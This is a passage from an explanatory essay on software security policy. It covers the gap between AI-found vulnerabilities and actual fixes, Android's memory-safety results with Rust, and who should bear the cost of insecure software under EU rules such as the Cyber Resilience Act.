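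Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it and written, released and installed a fix. Microsoft has enough engineers to confirm flaws and release fixes on a very large scale, but the results of Anthropic's Glasswing programme suggest that many other software makers do not. Under Glasswing, Anthropic's models find flaws in widely used software, and people report them to the maintainers. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that maintainers had received, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

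By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent. The share eventually fixed will probably be higher, because some reports were recent and the ledger may not include every repair. AI can also help write the fixes. But a maintainer still has to check that each one doesn't break other people's software, and a volunteer with fifty new reports may not have time to check every fix.

Installing patches is slow as well. CISA's August review found that critical infrastructure organisations were patching exploited flaws faster than before but still missing the recommended deadlines, according to SecurityBrief UK. A power company cannot restart a control system whenever a patch arrives. In September, the agency stopped publishing its weekly vulnerability lists so that it could help organisations choose which flaws to deal with first (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part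 of shift to prioritization approach*). Prioritising is useful, but it means accepting that organisations cannot deal with every flaw at once.

The case for patching is therefore strongest for hosted services and for products like Firefox, whose maker can write fixes quickly and send them to users automatically. It is much weaker for neglected open-source packages and for equipment that customers have to update themselves.

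### Android and memory-safe languages

Google's work on its phone operating system, Android, is the best-measured example of removing a class of flaw. Much of Android is written in C and C++, languages in which a program can accidentally read or write the wrong part of memory. An attacker can sometimes use such a mistake to take control of the program. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes. One of them, Rust, checks memory use when a program is built and rejects code that breaks its rules, except in sections the programmer has marked as unsafe.

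Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages around 2019, while leaving most of the old code in place. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), by Vander Stoep and Rebert of Google, reports that memory flaws fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall simply because other flaws became more common. By 2025 the share was below 20 per cent, according to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

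Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is about 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The ratio may exaggerate the difference, because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, and Google made all the measurements itself. Even if the true ratio were a tenth as large, C and C++ would still have about 500 times as many vulnerabilities per line as Rust.

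Writing in Rust did not slow Google's programmers down. Google had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and reviewing them took 25 per cent less time. Some of the difference may be due to who wrote the Rust code or what it was for, but the figures are still evidence against the common fear that safer code must take longer to produce.

#### Why the old code can stay

Memory flaws are concentrated in new code. Code that is otherwise left alone tends to become safer with age because people gradually find and fix its mistakes. Vander Stoep and Rebert estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Rewriting an entire product would be expensive and would mostly replace its older code, which is the safest part.

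Suppose a product has 1,000 undiscovered memory flaws. Its maker finds and fixes half of the remaining ones every two years, while new code adds about 350 a year, so the total stays the same. The maker could use AI to find and fix flaws four times as fast, write all its new code in a memory-safe language, or do both.

| Undiscovered flaws | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
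| No change | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fixing four times as fast | 297 | 253 | 250 |
| New code adds no memory flaws | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Both | 63 | 4 | Fewer than 1 |

Fixing flaws faster gives the better result at first, which supports Mozilla's decision to use AI on old code immediately. But the total then levels off because new code keeps adding flaws, and a product's defects are finite only if its maker stops adding more. If AI also helps programmers write more unsafe code, the total will level off at a higher number. Preventing flaws also avoids the need for patches, so customers who are slow to update benefit as much as everyone else.

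The figures in the example are invented, and no large product will reach zero, because some code has to stay in C or C++ and Rust's unsafe sections can still contain memory errors. Memory safety also doesn't prevent other kinds of flaw. A Rust program can omit the check that compares two tenants, or give a chatbot access to every support ticket. These flaws need their own structural changes.

### Who pays for insecure products

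Makers often don't adopt safer design without a law, even when it works well. The usual economic explanation is that the maker pays for the work while its customers suffer most of the losses. Suppose a safer default would cost a maker €2 million once, and its 20,000 customers each lose an average of €400 a year without it. Together the customers lose €8 million a year, so the change is worth making. But the maker gains nothing unless customers will pay more for the safer product, and they usually can't tell which product is safer.

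Zabierek and Lord (2026), who founded a non-profit to promote secure design after leaving CISA, make this argument from experience in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*. They say the industry rewards speed to market over safety, so the burden of staying safe falls on the people least able to carry it. They accept that customers should install updates and use AI for defence, but think this "can't keep pace" with the flaws makers keep producing. Their institute depends on donations to this cause, but their argument about incentives is standard in economics.

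Some evidence suggests that responsibility changes behaviour. *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), by Anderson and Moore, compares how banks handled fraud at cash machines. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong. British banks could more easily leave the customer with the loss, and the paper reports that they became careless, which led to a wave of fraud. The two countries' banks differ in many ways, so this is not a controlled test, but it fits the theory that whoever pays for a failure will work harder to prevent it.

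CISA compares software with cars in the 1960s, when seat belts and stronger frames saved more lives than better responses to accidents. The comparison works well for defaults, since drivers couldn't have been expected to design their own crumple zones. It works less well for liability, because attackers, unlike road hazards, deliberately search for weak points, and even a careful software maker may not foresee what they will find.

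If makers had to pay for every breach, they would pay for some losses they could not reasonably have prevented. They might raise prices, avoid useful features or stop serving risky customers such as hospitals. Customers would also have less reason to secure their own accounts. It makes more sense to hold makers responsible for well-known mistakes and unsafe defaults. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly takes this approach, for instance by prohibiting products with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities. As cheap AI searches reveal more flaws before products go on sale, that duty will become stricter.

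The Act's fines go to governments, not to the people who suffered losses. Compensation comes under a separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals will be able to claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data caused by defective software, without having to show that the maker was negligent. The directive also covers software provided as a hosted service. But businesses cannot use it to recover their own losses, so a company in the position of Drift's customers would still depend mainly on its contract.

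A bank as large as JPMorganChase can negotiate such a contract, but a dentist with five employees has to accept the supplier's terms. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) reported that some people expected the US to address this imbalance through liability and saw the agency's voluntary guidance as a first step. In January 2026, the US moved in the other direction when it withdrew the attestation requirement.

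In its 2022 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that complying with the Cyber Resilience Act would cost up to €29 billion, in a market with a turnover of about €1,485 billion. It expected the Act to reduce companies' losses from security incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The Commission was arguing for its own proposal, and nobody can estimate with much accuracy the cost of attacks that have not happened. But the benefits could be far smaller than predicted and still exceed the cost.

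### The burden on small makers

Average costs can hide a serious problem for small companies. If a risk assessment, documentation and testing together cost €50,000, that is 10 per cent of an annual turnover of €500,000, but 0.005 per cent of one of €1 billion. The larger company also has lawyers and security engineers on staff. Duties meant to restrain large makers could therefore reduce the competition they face.

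The maximum fines can also take a larger share of a smaller maker's turnover. A maker with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover, while the limit for the largest companies is 2.5 per cent. Such a large fine is unlikely because authorities must consider a company's size when they set the amount. The Act also allows small makers to use simpler documentation, and companies with fewer than 50 staff and modest finances cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour early-warning deadline.

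The American experience provides limited evidence about the burden. Steve Lipner, who helped create Microsoft's development process, now runs SAFECode, a software industry group. His paper *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* says the group did not find the cancelled requirement especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would already do most of the work. That is a good answer for large makers, but a small company without such a programme would have to create one, and critics worry about that expense.

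Some of that expense is worth imposing. A three-person company can sell software that thousands of customers connect to their email, and the break-in at Context.ai showed how much harm an attack on a small supplier can do. Some of the most useful protections are cheap, such as giving each device its own password or asking for narrower permissions. Paperwork that does not change the product is harder to justify. Governments could reduce it by providing free testing tools and ready-made documents for common kinds of software, while keeping the same rules on unsafe defaults for everyone.
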